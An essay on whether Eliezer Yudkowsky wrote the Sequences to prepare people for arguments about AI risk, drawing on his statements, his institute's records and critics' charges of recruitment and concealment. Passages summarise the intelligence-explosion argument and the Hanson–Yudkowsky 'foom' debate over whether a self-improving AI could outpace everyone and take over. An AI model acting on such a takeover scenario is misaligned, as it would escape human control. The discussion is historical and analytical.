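# Did Yudkowsky write the Sequences to produce people who could understand AI risk?

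## What the Sequences are and what is claimed about them

The Sequences are several hundred essays on reasoning, science, ethics and artificial intelligence (AI) that Eliezer Yudkowsky published as blog posts between 2006 and 2009. Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who works on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. This non-profit changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. Most of the essays are about human thinking, including how people fool themselves, what counts as evidence and how to change one's mind. According to a common account, though, Yudkowsky wrote them to help people understand the danger from advanced AI, because they could not follow his arguments about it until they had learned to reason better.

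The argument about danger is roughly that an AI able to redesign itself could use each improvement to find the next, and so move quickly from human-level ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky calls this an intelligence explosion, a term he borrowed from I. J. Good. Great ability would not bring good goals with it, because almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). So unless the builders had got the goals right beforehand, people would face something much more capable than themselves whose goals differed from theirs.

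Yudkowsky originally used the term "Friendly AI" for a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for humanity. In *Minds*, an introduction he wrote for the 2015 edition of the essays, Rob Bensinger described the theory of Friendly AI as closer to a collection of basic mathematical and philosophical questions than to a set of programming objectives. This may help explain why someone worried about AI spent years writing about philosophy.

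### Two blogs and a book

Most of the essays first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006. Its main writers were Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, but one of the earliest snapshots of the site lists 21 contributors, including Bostrom, according to Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*. Yudkowsky posted daily from August 2007 until May 2009. On his own website, he says he suspected that he would write faster if he made himself publish every day. He puts the readership at around 250,000 page views a month.

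Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a community blog, near the end of this run. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* dates the launch to February 2009, while the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, dates it to early March. Both dates fit Rice's account, in which a test version went live on 26 February with none of the old posts and only administrators able to post, and ordinary users could post from 5 March. Yudkowsky then moved his Overcoming Bias essays to the new site as its first content.

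Because LessWrong hosts the essays, people often say that Yudkowsky wrote them for that site. *Rationality: Abridged* (2018), a reader's book-length summary, calls them the "Less Wrong Sequences of 2006-2009", although its glossary correctly says that most of the content first appeared on Overcoming Bias. LessWrong did not exist before late February 2009, so only essays from the last few months of the series could have been written for it. The mistake matters to the question of motive because it suggests that he was filling a site he had built to gather followers. For most of the period, he was writing on Overcoming Bias, which he shared with an economist who disagreed with him about AI.

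The Sequences are named for the ordered series into which Yudkowsky grouped the posts, though only about half of the essays belonged to one, according to the Alignment Forum's index of the original groupings. Readers had no standard order to follow other than by date. To provide one, MIRI released an e-book edited by Bensinger, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, on 12 March 2015. Bensinger's release post, *Rationality* (2015), lists 333 essays, 58 of which had never been part of a named sequence, arranged in 26 new or revised sequences lettered A to Z. The book also includes five older essays, six introductions by Bensinger and a short preface in which Yudkowsky lists what he thought he had done wrong. It is about 600,000 words long.

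### Where AI appears in the six books

The 26 sequences make up six books. MIRI's release announcement, *Rationality* (2015), described the collection's central focus as probability theory and the sciences of mind, applied to personal dilemmas and philosophical controversies. That description doesn't mention AI, and AI is not the main subject of any of the six books.

| Book | Subject | Essays mainly about AI or minds in general |
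| --- | --- | --- |
| I. Map and Territory | What beliefs are, what counts as evidence, and why some "explanations" explain nothing | 0 |
| II. How to Actually Change Your Mind | Confirmation bias, rationalization, political tribalism and group conformity | 0 |
| III. The Machine in the Ghost | Evolution, goal-directed systems, and how words and concepts work | 10 |
| IV. Mere Reality | Physical law, consciousness, quantum mechanics, and science as a method | 2 |
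| V. Mere Goodness | Human values and how to reason about them | 10 |
| VI. Becoming Stronger | Yudkowsky's own early mistakes, hard problems, and groups that practice rationality | 0 |

Judging by their titles and the editor's descriptions of the sequences, 22 of the 333 essays in Yudkowsky's *Rationality*, or about 7 percent, are mainly about how to build an AI, what an AI would do, or how minds and goal-directed systems work when one does not assume they are human. This count excludes essays that only use AI as an example.

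The ten in Book III make up one whole sequence, "Fragile Purposes", which Bensinger describes as moving from human thought and evolution to minds and goal-directed systems at their most general. They include "Artificial Addition", "Ghosts in the Machine" and "Humans in Funny Suits", which is about how hard people find it to imagine aliens fundamentally different from themselves. According to the *Rationality Reading Group*'s summary, "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion" explains why Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion would be far more powerful than one would guess from the pace of human progress. Two of the ten, "Leaky Generalizations" and "Lost Purposes", are as much about people as about minds in general, and a stricter reader would not count them.

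The ten in *Mere Goodness* are "Fake Utility Functions", "Detached Lever Fallacy", "Dreams of AI Design", "The Design Space of Minds-in-General", "No Universally Compelling Arguments", "Created Already in Motion", "Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps", "Magical Categories", "Sympathetic Minds" and "Value is Fragile". They make up more than a quarter of the book's 35 essays. The two in Book IV are "That Alien Message" and "My Childhood Role Model". Only about eight of the 22 are about AI specifically rather than minds in general. For comparison, one sequence in *The Machine in the Ghost*, on how people misuse words, has 28 essays.

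Book VI is hard to classify because several of the twelve autobiographical essays in its opening sequence describe Yudkowsky's past mistakes about AI. *Becoming Stronger* presents the sequence as an account of his biggest philosophical blunders, with advice on how others might do better, so the table lists it as autobiography. Counting all twelve essays as being about AI would bring the total to 34, or about 10 percent.

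### The debate that the e-book leaves out

The e-book omits much of what Yudkowsky wrote about AI in these years. In November and December 2008, he and Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias about whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to outpace everyone else, which they called "foom". MIRI published the exchange as a separate volume in 2013.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that keeps using its tools to make better tools until it can "take over the world". The nearest real case he found was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could speed up their own improvement. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from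 a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect one AI, or a small team of them, to do what Engelbart could not. Yudkowsky replied by pointing to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought that recursivity and differences in how the competitors are built were a large part of why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

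Yudkowsky wrote 25 of the 55 chapters in the original debate. Two of them are also in the e-book, "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion" as one of the 22 essays on AI or minds in general and "Is That Your True Rejection?" as an essay on disagreement. Adding the other 23 chapters to the 22 gives 45 essays on AI or minds in general out of 356, or about 13 percent. Including the twelve autobiographical essays brings the total to 57, or 16 percent. Readers will sort some essays differently, but only a very loose definition would bring the share anywhere near half.

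### What the count can and cannot show about purpose

The low share of essays about AI rules out the idea that the Sequences are mainly a work about AI with some advice on thinking attached. But it barely helps us decide why Yudkowsky wrote them. If he wanted to prepare people for the argument about AI, he would have spent most of his time on the preparation, so most of the essays would be about evidence, bias and belief. The same would be true if he simply cared about good reasoning.

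Counting essays by main subject also misses those that support the argument about AI without being about AI. For example, Book V's essays on why simple theories of human value fail contain a large part of the case that an AI's goals will be hard to specify, even when they don't mention machines.

An essay can discuss AI at length without being meant to persuade anyone about AI. In his introduction to the e-book, Bensinger calls it a book about human rationality in which AI is useful as a source of simple illustrations. He quotes Yudkowsky's first post on Overcoming Bias, "The Martial Art of Rationality", where Yudkowsky says he learned what he knew about rationality by wrestling with the problem of building a general AI. The examples may only reflect where his ideas came from. But Bensinger also writes that part of Yudkowsky's goal in discussing rationality was to find out which biases stop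 people from predicting and preparing for great upheavals. That is much closer to the common account, though it is an editor's description from 2015 and covers only part of Yudkowsky's goal.

Another weakness of using the e-book is that Bensinger selected its contents years afterwards. The Alignment Forum's index lists dozens of original posts that he left out, including most of a long series on what a good future would be like. Learning about Yudkowsky's aims requires looking at what he said about them and at what he and his institute did.

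### The claim in three parts

The common account has more than one version. The You On AI Field Guide's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* presents the essays as preparing humanity in general for AI risk, because people had to learn to think clearly before they could get safely through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. LessWrong's history of itself gives a narrower version. It begins on SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had created, where superintelligent AI was a main topic and where he was often frustrated that the people he argued with could not think in ways he found obviously rational. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. He then worked on AI safety directly, made less progress than he wanted, and turned to teaching the reasoning skills that AI safety research requires, hoping to find and train new researchers.

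Producing a public that can follow an argument is a different project from producing a small number of people who can do original mathematics on Friendly AI, and essays might succeed at one and fail at the other. Both accounts were also written by other people after the event, so they show what people believe about Yudkowsky's motive but are weak evidence of the motive itself. Both also combine three questions that need different kinds of evidence.

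Whether Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences so that readers could follow the argument about AI depends on what he intended. His own statements are the most direct evidence of that, especially any he made while he was still writing the essays, before they had a reputation for him to explain.

Preparing readers for the AI argument may not have been Yudkowsky's only aim, or his main one. He could also have wanted to improve people's reasoning for its own sake, or to attract supporters and staff for the Singularity Institute. LessWrong described itself as a "community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality", and it opened with a ban on discussing AI. This can be read as a sign that rationality was the real subject, or as a sensible way to build an audience first. The institute's plans and reports from the time help to distinguish these readings, though the institute may have wanted different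 things from the essays than Yudkowsky did.

Whether the Sequences changed readers' minds or brought them into AI safety is a separate question from whether Yudkowsky intended that. The evidence about their effect concerns who read the essays, what those readers went on to do, and whether they would have done it anyway.

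## What Yudkowsky has said about his reasons

Yudkowsky has explained his reasons several times, to different audiences. Some of his explanations are about why he wrote on reasoning at all, while others are only about why he wrote daily blog posts instead of papers or a book.

### Why he blogged

In September 2007, after about a hundred posts on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky answered a commenter who had asked why he was posting. His answer, "Why I'm Blooking", is about his working habits. A paper took him four months of full-time work, although he could write most emails about as fast as he could type. He suspected that he kept rereading and adjusting old sentences instead of adding new ones. The science fiction author James Hogan had once told Yudkowsky that he got more done on a typewriter, because it stopped him from tinkering until the second draft. The daily deadline had a similar effect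 on Yudkowsky, because he had to publish each post instead of perfecting it.

In answer to a commenter's question, Yudkowsky said he wanted the posts as raw material for a "blook", a book made from edited blog posts, with readers' comments as feedback. He didn't say what the book was for or give AI as a reason for writing, though he mentioned that he had kept up the daily posts while preparing two talks for the Singularity Summit, his institute's conference. The question left room for an answer about AI, but he was explaining his writing schedule and had little reason to go into his larger aims. The omission is therefore only weak evidence that AI was not among them.

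Yudkowsky gave the same practical reason when he answered readers' questions in January 2010. In a reader's *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A*, he calls himself "unacceptably slow" at writing books and describes daily posting as one way around that. He was then preparing the book, with the working title *The Art of Rationality*, and was using mind-mapping software to work out what he had said in the posts and how the points related. He wouldn't have needed to do that if he had followed a detailed syllabus, so he probably didn't plan the Sequences post by post, whatever he wanted them to achieve.

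### "First, produce rationalists"

Yudkowsky said much more about his purposes in early 2009, as he was preparing to move to LessWrong. On 7 February he published "The Thing That I Protect" on Overcoming Bias. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Thing That I Protect*, reposted a LessWrong wiki summary that says the cause that drives Yudkowsky is a future much better than the present, rather than Friendly AI or even the preservation of human values. If so, AI was a means to that future for him, and teaching people to reason could be another.

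Two days later, in *And Say No More Of It*, he told the same readers about his "ulterior motives". He wrote that he had spent years trying to launch a movement around the Singularity, the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, but it "just wasn't getting traction". One of the simpler of his many motives for blogging was therefore to produce rationalists first and then try to recruit some of them. By rationalists he meant people who can "shut up and multiply", his phrase for acting on a calculation even when it feels wrong.

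He also explained why anyone would start so far from the goal, by working backwards from a finished AI. He argued that nobody should run a Friendly AI before working out the theory, which requires theorists. The project would therefore need mathematically gifted people who understand "on a deep gut level" that minds are part of nature, and steady funding to pay them. It would find neither until it had attracted enough general interest. Essays on reasoning could help by preparing possible researchers and by increasing the number of people willing to support them.

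The same post contains some of the best evidence that he valued rationality for its own sake. He wrote that if there were no problem of Friendly AI, he would probably have been devoting more or less his entire life to cultivating human rationality for years already. He also thought that recruiting would fail if he treated the teaching as a pretext. He had to care about the rationalist community for itself and accept that many of its members would never join the cause. Sincere teaching and recruitment are therefore compatible explanations, since Yudkowsky believed that successful recruitment depended on sincere teaching.

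This also helps explain why Yudkowsky asked for a ban on discussing AI when LessWrong opened. One reason he gave was that he had been writing too much about the Singularity. He apologized to readers who had no interest in it, explaining that he was finally getting out ideas that had built up "painfully" for years. He also wanted the new site to have a more general audience, and he thought Friendly AI drained people's enthusiasm for ordinary preliminary work, such as handing out flyers, because that work seemed dull beside the final goal. The ban protected rationality as a subject, but he also expected it to help his cause. In the longer run, he wanted Friendly AI to be one of several causes that people sometimes discussed on LessWrong, which he thought would be enough to recruit a fraction of them.

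Yudkowsky made a similar argument on LessWrong in "Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes" (2009). He argued that many causes, from atheism to marijuana legalization, benefit when people reason better, because it takes a little more rationality than usual to see the case for them. He called his own institute, now MIRI, an extreme example. After years of getting bogged down, he had "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". "Recursed" is a programming term, and here it means roughly that he put the main problem aside to work on one that it depended on.

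Yudkowsky added that not all the rationalists he created would be interested in his project, "and that's fine". This was generous but also strategic, because if supporters of other causes taught a little rationality too, each cause would lose some of the people its supporters had trained and gain some trained by others.

Yudkowsky published *Go Forth and Create the Art!* on 23 April, as the daily posts were coming to an end. As in his first post, he traced his techniques to his own projects, and he said this was why so many of them were about explaining the mind without mystery. He thought most people who try to improve human thinking quickly go wrong and invent fake answers. He hoped his essays would get readers past that point so they could develop the rest of the art themselves. He compared this task to his work in AI but said nothing about recruiting anyone for that work. The two-month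 ban was still in force, so the omission is weak evidence about his reasons.

### The explanation he gave Baez

Later in 2009, Yudkowsky gave a talk called "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks" at the Singularity Summit. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he began with how irrational people are and gave the conjunction fallacy as one example. In this fallacy, people find a story more plausible when it has more details, although each extra detail makes it less probable. The reporter thought the example was ridiculous because plausible does not mean probable. The talk shows Yudkowsky connecting the subject of the Sequences to large risks for an audience interested in AI, though it wasn't a statement about why he had written them.

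He made the connection explicit in a 2011 interview with the mathematician John Baez. Baez had the impression from LessWrong that Yudkowsky was trying to start a community of people who wanted to become more rational, and asked him to describe his goals. Yudkowsky replied that his long-term goals hadn't changed. He wanted intelligent life that began with humans to survive and thrive without losing its values, and he still thought self-improving AI was the best means. But after failing for a few years to get other people involved, he had realized that he needed to go back and explain the basics before they could follow "the advanced arguments". This reply, given about two years after the daily posts ended, nearly matches the common account that he wrote the Sequences to produce people who could understand AI risk. He also said that his institute had been growing faster since then, but that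 is a claim about results, not motive.

Yudkowsky told Baez that saving the world through AI research could not compete with a charity for kittens with rare diseases unless the audience knew about three ideas. The first was the affect heuristic, people's tendency to judge things by the feelings they arouse. The second was marginal expected utility, the good one can expect from a little more money or effort. The third was scope insensitivity, people's failure to care more when larger numbers are at stake.

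Yudkowsky's 2007 post on scope insensitivity opens with a study by William Desvousges and colleagues, who asked three groups how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. They told each group a different number of birds.

| Birds saved | Average amount offered | Amount per bird |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.044 cents |

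On average, people offered only 10 percent more to save a hundred times as many birds. Each group saw only one number, so nobody could adjust their answer by comparing it with the others. Yudkowsky quoted the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, who suggested that people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil, an image that is much the same however many birds there are.

To see how this could weaken an argument about extinction, suppose a donor has to choose between a charity that will certainly save 1,000 lives and a research project that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the deaths of all eight billion people on Earth. Multiplying lives by probability gives 1,000 for the charity and 80,000 for the research, so the research is 80 times better on this measure.

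Now suppose the donor's concern for people grows as slowly as the offers for birds did, by 10 percent for each hundredfold increase. Eight billion is eight million times 1,000, or nearly three and a half hundredfold increases, so the donor's concern for everyone on Earth is only about 1.4 times their concern for the thousand people. After allowing for the 1 in 100,000 chance, the research seems to the donor about 70,000 times worse than the charity.

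The figures are invented, and nobody's concern follows such an exact rule. But the example shows how a donor could accept every factual premise of the argument and still feel that it isn't worth acting on. Teaching the donor about scope insensitivity might help by encouraging them to multiply instead of relying on the feeling. It wouldn't help if the donor distrusted the 1 in 100,000 figure, as one reasonably might.

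All three ideas that Yudkowsky named are about deciding what to support. None of them would persuade someone who doubts, as Hanson did, that an AI could rapidly improve itself. To assess the factual premises, readers would need different basics, such as how minds work and why an AI's goals need not resemble ours. The Sequences cover those subjects too, but the example he gave Baez is about caring enough, not about understanding.

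Yudkowsky had suggested another way to deal with people's weak response to large numbers. In "Common Interest of Many Causes", he wrote that "The human brain can't grasp large stakes" and concluded that it was often better to present a project as a cool thing to do than as the best thing to do. This approach doesn't require people to overcome the bias, so while he thought some people needed training before they would take up his cause, he didn't think every supporter did.

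### What he said later

In his preface to MIRI's edition of the 2015 e-book, Yudkowsky explains what he had been trying to do by saying that there is a valuable way of thinking that schools do not teach. It is best known from science, where people test their ideas and give up those that fail, but he thought it applied just as much to daily life. He had written the posts to help people solve "big, difficult, important problems", but by 2015 he thought he should have written them to help people in their everyday lives.

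That admission counts against the idea that he set out to write a self-help book. It fits the common account well enough, since making AI safe is a big, difficult and important problem. But Yudkowsky doesn't say in the preface that AI was the aim, or give readers any reason to suspect it. He may no longer have seen the essays that way, or he may have left AI out because he was introducing a book to general readers, much as he had kept the topic off LessWrong at the start to avoid narrowing the audience.

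In a 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Yudkowsky said the Sequences had other purposes but were "first and foremost" an attempt to replace himself, because his health was poor and getting worse. He thought there must be other people, some of them smarter than he was, who needed only a few hints to do what he did. He called the essays an instruction manual for these "young Eliezers" and said such people had not really appeared.

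Patel then asked whether finding a replacement to work on AI had been the main goal from the beginning. Yudkowsky said that in 2008 he had two projects, more or less. One was AI, and the other was raising civilization to a higher level by improving how people form their beliefs. AI became the main thing "as we ran out of time to improve civilization". When Patel asked for a year, he pointed to 2015–2017, when he noticed that AI kept moving faster than he had expected.

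### How much weight the statements can bear

In both of the 2009 essays and in the interview with Baez, Yudkowsky says he turned to teaching after a direct approach failed. He therefore didn't invent this story after the Sequences had become well known. He also had little to gain by telling Overcoming Bias readers about his ulterior motives, since he knew some of them were tired of hearing about the Singularity. The February 2009 post is therefore the strongest testimony for the common account.

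This statement is weaker evidence of why he began, because he had already been posting daily for about eighteen months when he made it. His explanation from September 2007 doesn't mention recruiting or AI as a purpose. The phrase "after years of bogging down" suggests that he had changed course before he started the Sequences, but he wrote it near the end of them. He may have had the plan from the start, or may have come to see his blogging as part of a plan once it had attracted an audience.

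The statements also differ on what kind of reader he hoped to produce. In 2009 he spoke of recruits and supporters, in 2011 of people who could follow an argument, and in 2023 of people who could replace him. *Go Forth and Create the Art!* hints at the last idea, with his hope that "similar machinery might be born inside" his readers. But he was asking them to take on their own challenges and report what they learned, which is different from taking over his job. The phrase "first and foremost" probably reflects, in part, his later disappointment that nobody had replaced him.

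His claim that AI became the main thing only as time ran out is harder to reconcile with what he said earlier. In the January 2010 video, he called the present "crunch time for the entire human species" and described the effort going into Friendly AI as "ludicrously low". A year earlier, he wrote that he would probably be giving his life to rationality if the problem of Friendly AI did not exist. He could have meant in 2023 that AI became more urgent and left no time for anything else. But if he meant that AI had once been no more important to him than improving civilization, that conflicts with what he wrote in 2009.

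## The institute's records and the charge of recruitment

The Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with AI, paid Yudkowsky a salary while he wrote the Sequences, so his colleagues' comments on the work are a useful check on his own account. In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organization that evaluates charities, interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the institute. They told him that Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two "readable, marketable books". The institute was spending around $500,000 a year. About $80,000 of that, or roughly a sixth, went to Yudkowsky, its best-paid employee, who was mostly writing about how to think.

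Murray and his colleagues divided the institute's work into four categories. Two were theoretical research on Friendly AI (FAI) and academic publication, which they hoped would raise the institute's prestige. A third was "Evangelism", which meant getting more people interested and "laying the groundwork for building an FAI team in the future". The fourth covered the plans of Michael Vassar, the institute's president, to organize good thinkers to work on problems outside AI, such as making sense of the research on diet.

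Karnofsky lists the books in his notes without putting them in a category. They fit best under evangelism, since they were neither theory nor academic papers. But they would also have suited Vassar's project, which the staff hoped would show that "skill at making sense of the world" exists. The interview shows that the institute wanted recruits and that the books could help find them, but not that Yudkowsky wrote the original posts for that reason.

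A colleague, almost certainly the institute researcher Carl Shulman, came closer to saying so later in 2011, while answering questions from LessWrong readers. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, calls him Carl in the same discussion. Shulman wrote that Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and the book had taken up much of Yudkowsky's time for several years, "in part to recruit a more substantial team" for work on Friendly AI. Yudkowsky planned to return to AI full time after finishing the book. Shulman knew the institute well, but he was replying to someone who doubted that it did any high-quality research, and recruitment was a respectable explanation for the shortage. "In part" also allows for other aims.

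A year later, Muehlhauser wrote in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that the institute had "largely focused on movement-building" for 12 years, through the Singularity Summit, LessWrong and other programs. The purpose was to build a community of supporters and "a pool of potential researchers". He thought there were now enough of both for the institute to concentrate on research, and he asked readers for donations to pay for it.

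Someone raising money for research has a reason to present years of blogging as the first stage of a plan. The figure of 12 years is also too neat. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of the institute's tax filings, found that the institute gave Yudkowsky grants for work on AI in 2002, 2003 and 2004, which doesn't sound like movement-building. The reviewer lists the completion of the Sequences and the founding of LessWrong among the institute's 2009 milestones but doesn't give a purpose for either.

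Yudkowsky still connected these activities with recruitment in October 2013. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said the strategy was to gather people who could map out the theoretical problems and to find the money to fund them. He wanted to leave "community growth stuff" as much as possible to the Center for Applied Rationality, a separate organization that had taken over the institute's interest in teaching people to reason.

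These statements agree with what Yudkowsky told his readers in February 2009, that he hoped to recruit some of the people he taught. But the statements all date from 2011 or later, so they can't establish whether he had that plan when he began.

### Did the project hide its interest in AI?

Some critics of the Sequences say that Yudkowsky and the institute promoted rationality to draw in people who would have dismissed the argument about AI if they had heard it first. RationalWiki, a website that criticizes pseudoscience, says in its article *LessWrong* that the community emphasized rationality "in order to attract those who might otherwise be skeptical of apocalyptic AI".

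They support this with a passage from a press article, apparently one the *New York Observer* published in July 2012. The reporter wrote that Vassar had admitted the institute had learned to hide some of its more radical ideas and emphasize rationality instead. "Hide" was the reporter's word, and the passage doesn't quote Vassar directly. The reporter also quoted Yudkowsky as saying that many people would be interested in thinking skills but "wouldn't necessarily buy into the whole 'save humanity' thing". Yudkowsky dismissed the *Observer*'s article as tabloid reporting. His quoted remark is close to what he wrote publicly in 2009, that it was fine if many rationalists never joined his cause.

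LessWrong's early ban on discussing AI is better evidence of concealment. When the site opened, its "About" page asked people to avoid mentioning the Singularity and artificial general intelligence until the end of April 2009. The stated reason was "to prevent topic drift while this community blog is being established". Users soon joked about "The Topics that Must Not be Named" and called Yudkowsky's employer "The Institute that Must Not be Named".

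The ban also applied to Yudkowsky's opponents. When one commenter listed his disagreements with Yudkowsky about AI, including his own view that logic and deduction would be almost irrelevant to it, another told him that the thread should go no further. A recruiter might gain from keeping such objections away from newcomers, but the rule also stopped Yudkowsky from making his own case to them, and it soon expired.

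He had also told people what he was doing, first in his post about "ulterior motives" on Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong. Many of LessWrong's first users came from Overcoming Bias, where he had debated AI with Hanson. Someone who discovered LessWrong in March 2009 might not have known any of this, but could easily have found out.

So the charge of concealment doesn't hold for the Sequences. At most, the 2012 article suggests that the institute later chose to lead with the subject more people liked. A participant in *Conversation Among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* describes a similar choice without alleging concealment. The participant says that people compared these ideas about AI to a religion by default, and suspects that this is why Yudkowsky had to "back up" and write the Sequences.

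### Did Yudkowsky start from the conclusion?

A reader who knew what Yudkowsky wanted could still worry that he had designed the lessons to lead to one answer. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, the journalist Gareth Watkins (2025) writes that Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences to win over commenters on his blog who weren't convinced that his ideas mattered to humanity's future. Watkins quotes a description of the e-book as beginning with Bayes' theorem and ending with a godlike AI that brings the reader back as an immortal simulation.

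The e-book doesn't end that way, since AI is not the main subject of its last part. Watkins also says LessWrong was founded before the Singularity Institute, although the institute is about nine years older. This makes him an unreliable source on a charge that depends on the order of events.

RationalWiki has stronger evidence, a remark in which Yudkowsky rated posts on LessWrong by "how much it helps construct a Friendly AI". The editors end the quotation there, but he went on to say "how much it gets people to participate in the human project", a much broader standard. Even so, someone who judges essays by how much they help a cause has a motive to teach whatever helps it.

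The comments on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a LessWrong post, contain an example of how this could work. One reader complained that too many new posts were about AI and cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them. Another replied that such topics helped people overcome the "absurdity heuristic", the habit of dismissing an idea because it sounds ridiculous. The first reader answered that it would be better to practice on ideas that sound absurd but have plenty of data behind them. This is a good objection, because people who learn that absurd-sounding ideas can be true from the Singularity, rather than from a well-established case, are being asked to accept a disputed idea along with the lesson.

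Yudkowsky had a test for reasoning of this kind. When Baez asked him about the principles of better thinking, he said that if he could convey only one idea, it would be the difference between rationality and rationalization. He asked Baez to imagine two boxes, one containing a diamond, with signs on both that give some indication of where it is. An honest investigator adds up the signs, then writes at the bottom of a page that Box A has, for example, a 37 percent chance of containing the diamond. But the owner of Box A could hire a clever salesman, who starts by writing "And therefore, Box A contains the diamond" at the bottom and then fills the page above with arguments.

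Once the salesman has written his conclusion at the bottom of the page, nothing he adds above it can change whether it is true. Suppose the diamond is equally likely to be in either box, and an honest investigator picks the right one 80 percent of the time. If she picks Box A, the probability that it holds the diamond rises from 50 to 80 percent. The salesman would pick Box A wherever the diamond was, so by Bayes' theorem his choice leaves the probability at 50 percent.

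By this rule, the fact that Yudkowsky wrote several hundred essays that support his view of AI is hardly any evidence that the view is correct. He was already giving talks about AI and the risk of extinction in 2005, before the first of the Sequences, so he had written his bottom line by then. Only the way he arrived at it matters. Even Watkins describes him as starting out ecstatic about superhuman intelligence and only later admitting that it could be dangerous. He could therefore rewrite his bottom line, but he did so before he wrote the Sequences, so the change doesn't show that the essays were an open inquiry.

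The same rule explains why a recruiting motive doesn't make the arguments false. Paying the salesman doesn't move the diamond to Box B. If he points out a sign on Box A, the buyer can inspect it, but can't rely on him to mention the signs on Box B. Similarly, Yudkowsky's motive is a reason to check his arguments and look for objections he may have left out. RationalWiki accepts part of this point, saying that the unusual interests of LessWrong's leading members have no bearing on how useful the site's explanations are.

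Many of the lessons are easy to check because Yudkowsky was reporting other people's research. RationalWiki complains that he took his explanations of cognitive biases "idea-for-idea from Kahneman". If so, that helps his defense, because Kahneman didn't do his research to support an argument about AI. Yudkowsky still chose which findings to teach. Scope insensitivity helps his case about AI risk, since it suggests that people care too little about enormous disasters. But he also taught the conjunction fallacy, which weakens any argument that needs many things to be true. If an argument depends on five independent steps and each has an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about 33 percent.

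A year after his interview, Karnofsky (2012) raised this problem in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, where he wrote that the institute's scenario was "far more specific and conjunctive than it appears at first glance". He had read most of the Sequences and disagreed with very little in them, yet he thought the institute's case for its work was wrong and badly argued. One of his reasons was that most software works like Google Maps, which finds and displays the best route but leaves the decision to the user. He saw no reason to assume that advanced AI would instead act on its own to achieve a goal. He thought there was a more than 90 percent chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or close to meaningless.

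The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research in 2009, was not convinced either. He called its central claim the "Scary Idea", roughly that an advanced AI will probably be disastrous unless its builders can prove it is Friendly. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics and had "not yet seen a clear logical argument" for the claim.

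Yudkowsky could have designed the essays to persuade and failed with these two readers. Karnofsky later retreated from his 2012 assessment, according to RationalWiki. But his initial reaction shows that someone could accept nearly all the lessons and still reject the conclusion, partly on grounds that Yudkowsky had taught.

### Did readers learn to defer to him?

Other critics say that the project made people dependent on Yudkowsky's judgment, or created a group that didn't listen to outsiders. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, by a graduate student in mathematics, raised concerns about Yudkowsky's claims about his own importance. Yudkowsky had said that if he died, a colleague would have to recognize "another Eliezer Yudkowsky" who could take over, and that he knew of no such person at the time. This earlier remark supports his 2023 statement that he had been looking for a replacement.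 The student thought such remarks put capable people off the subject of human extinction. The student also understood Vassar to believe that anyone put off so easily was too irrational to be useful, but said he might have misunderstood.

Karnofsky noticed a similar attitude two years later. He thought that when people rejected the institute's arguments, its staff and supporters often blamed poor reasoning instead of improving the arguments. He expected this to make them too selective about whom they hired and whose criticism they took seriously. He didn't think the Sequences justified the group's confidence in its own reasoning. He compared the Sequences to essays about what makes a good basketball player, which can be enjoyable and accurate even if the writer can't play. He added that if the institute was promoting rationality to win support, it was even more important to test whether its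 views came from better reasoning. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, replied that the complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing.

In the comments on the 2010 post, one reader compared LessWrong with two published checklists for identifying cults and decided that it was a likely cult by both. He wrote that many users accepted Yudkowsky's conclusions without being able to follow the mathematics, told anyone who argued to "read the Sequences", and often thought that those who still disagreed afterwards were too stupid to understand them. Another reader applied the same lists and reached the opposite conclusion. He believed that most users had not signed up for cryonics, although Yudkowsky recommended it, and he pointed out that comments arguing against it received plenty of votes. He found that only one of the six items on the first list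 applied strongly, which was having leaders who are set on achieving a particular goal, and that would also describe most charities. In 2014 the student added a note saying that he had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute and that his criticisms no longer applied to it.

LessWrong's response to Karnofsky is better evidence than either checklist. His long attack on the institute became the most popular post in LessWrong's history, according to RationalWiki. A group that simply deferred to Yudkowsky would hardly have given it so many votes.

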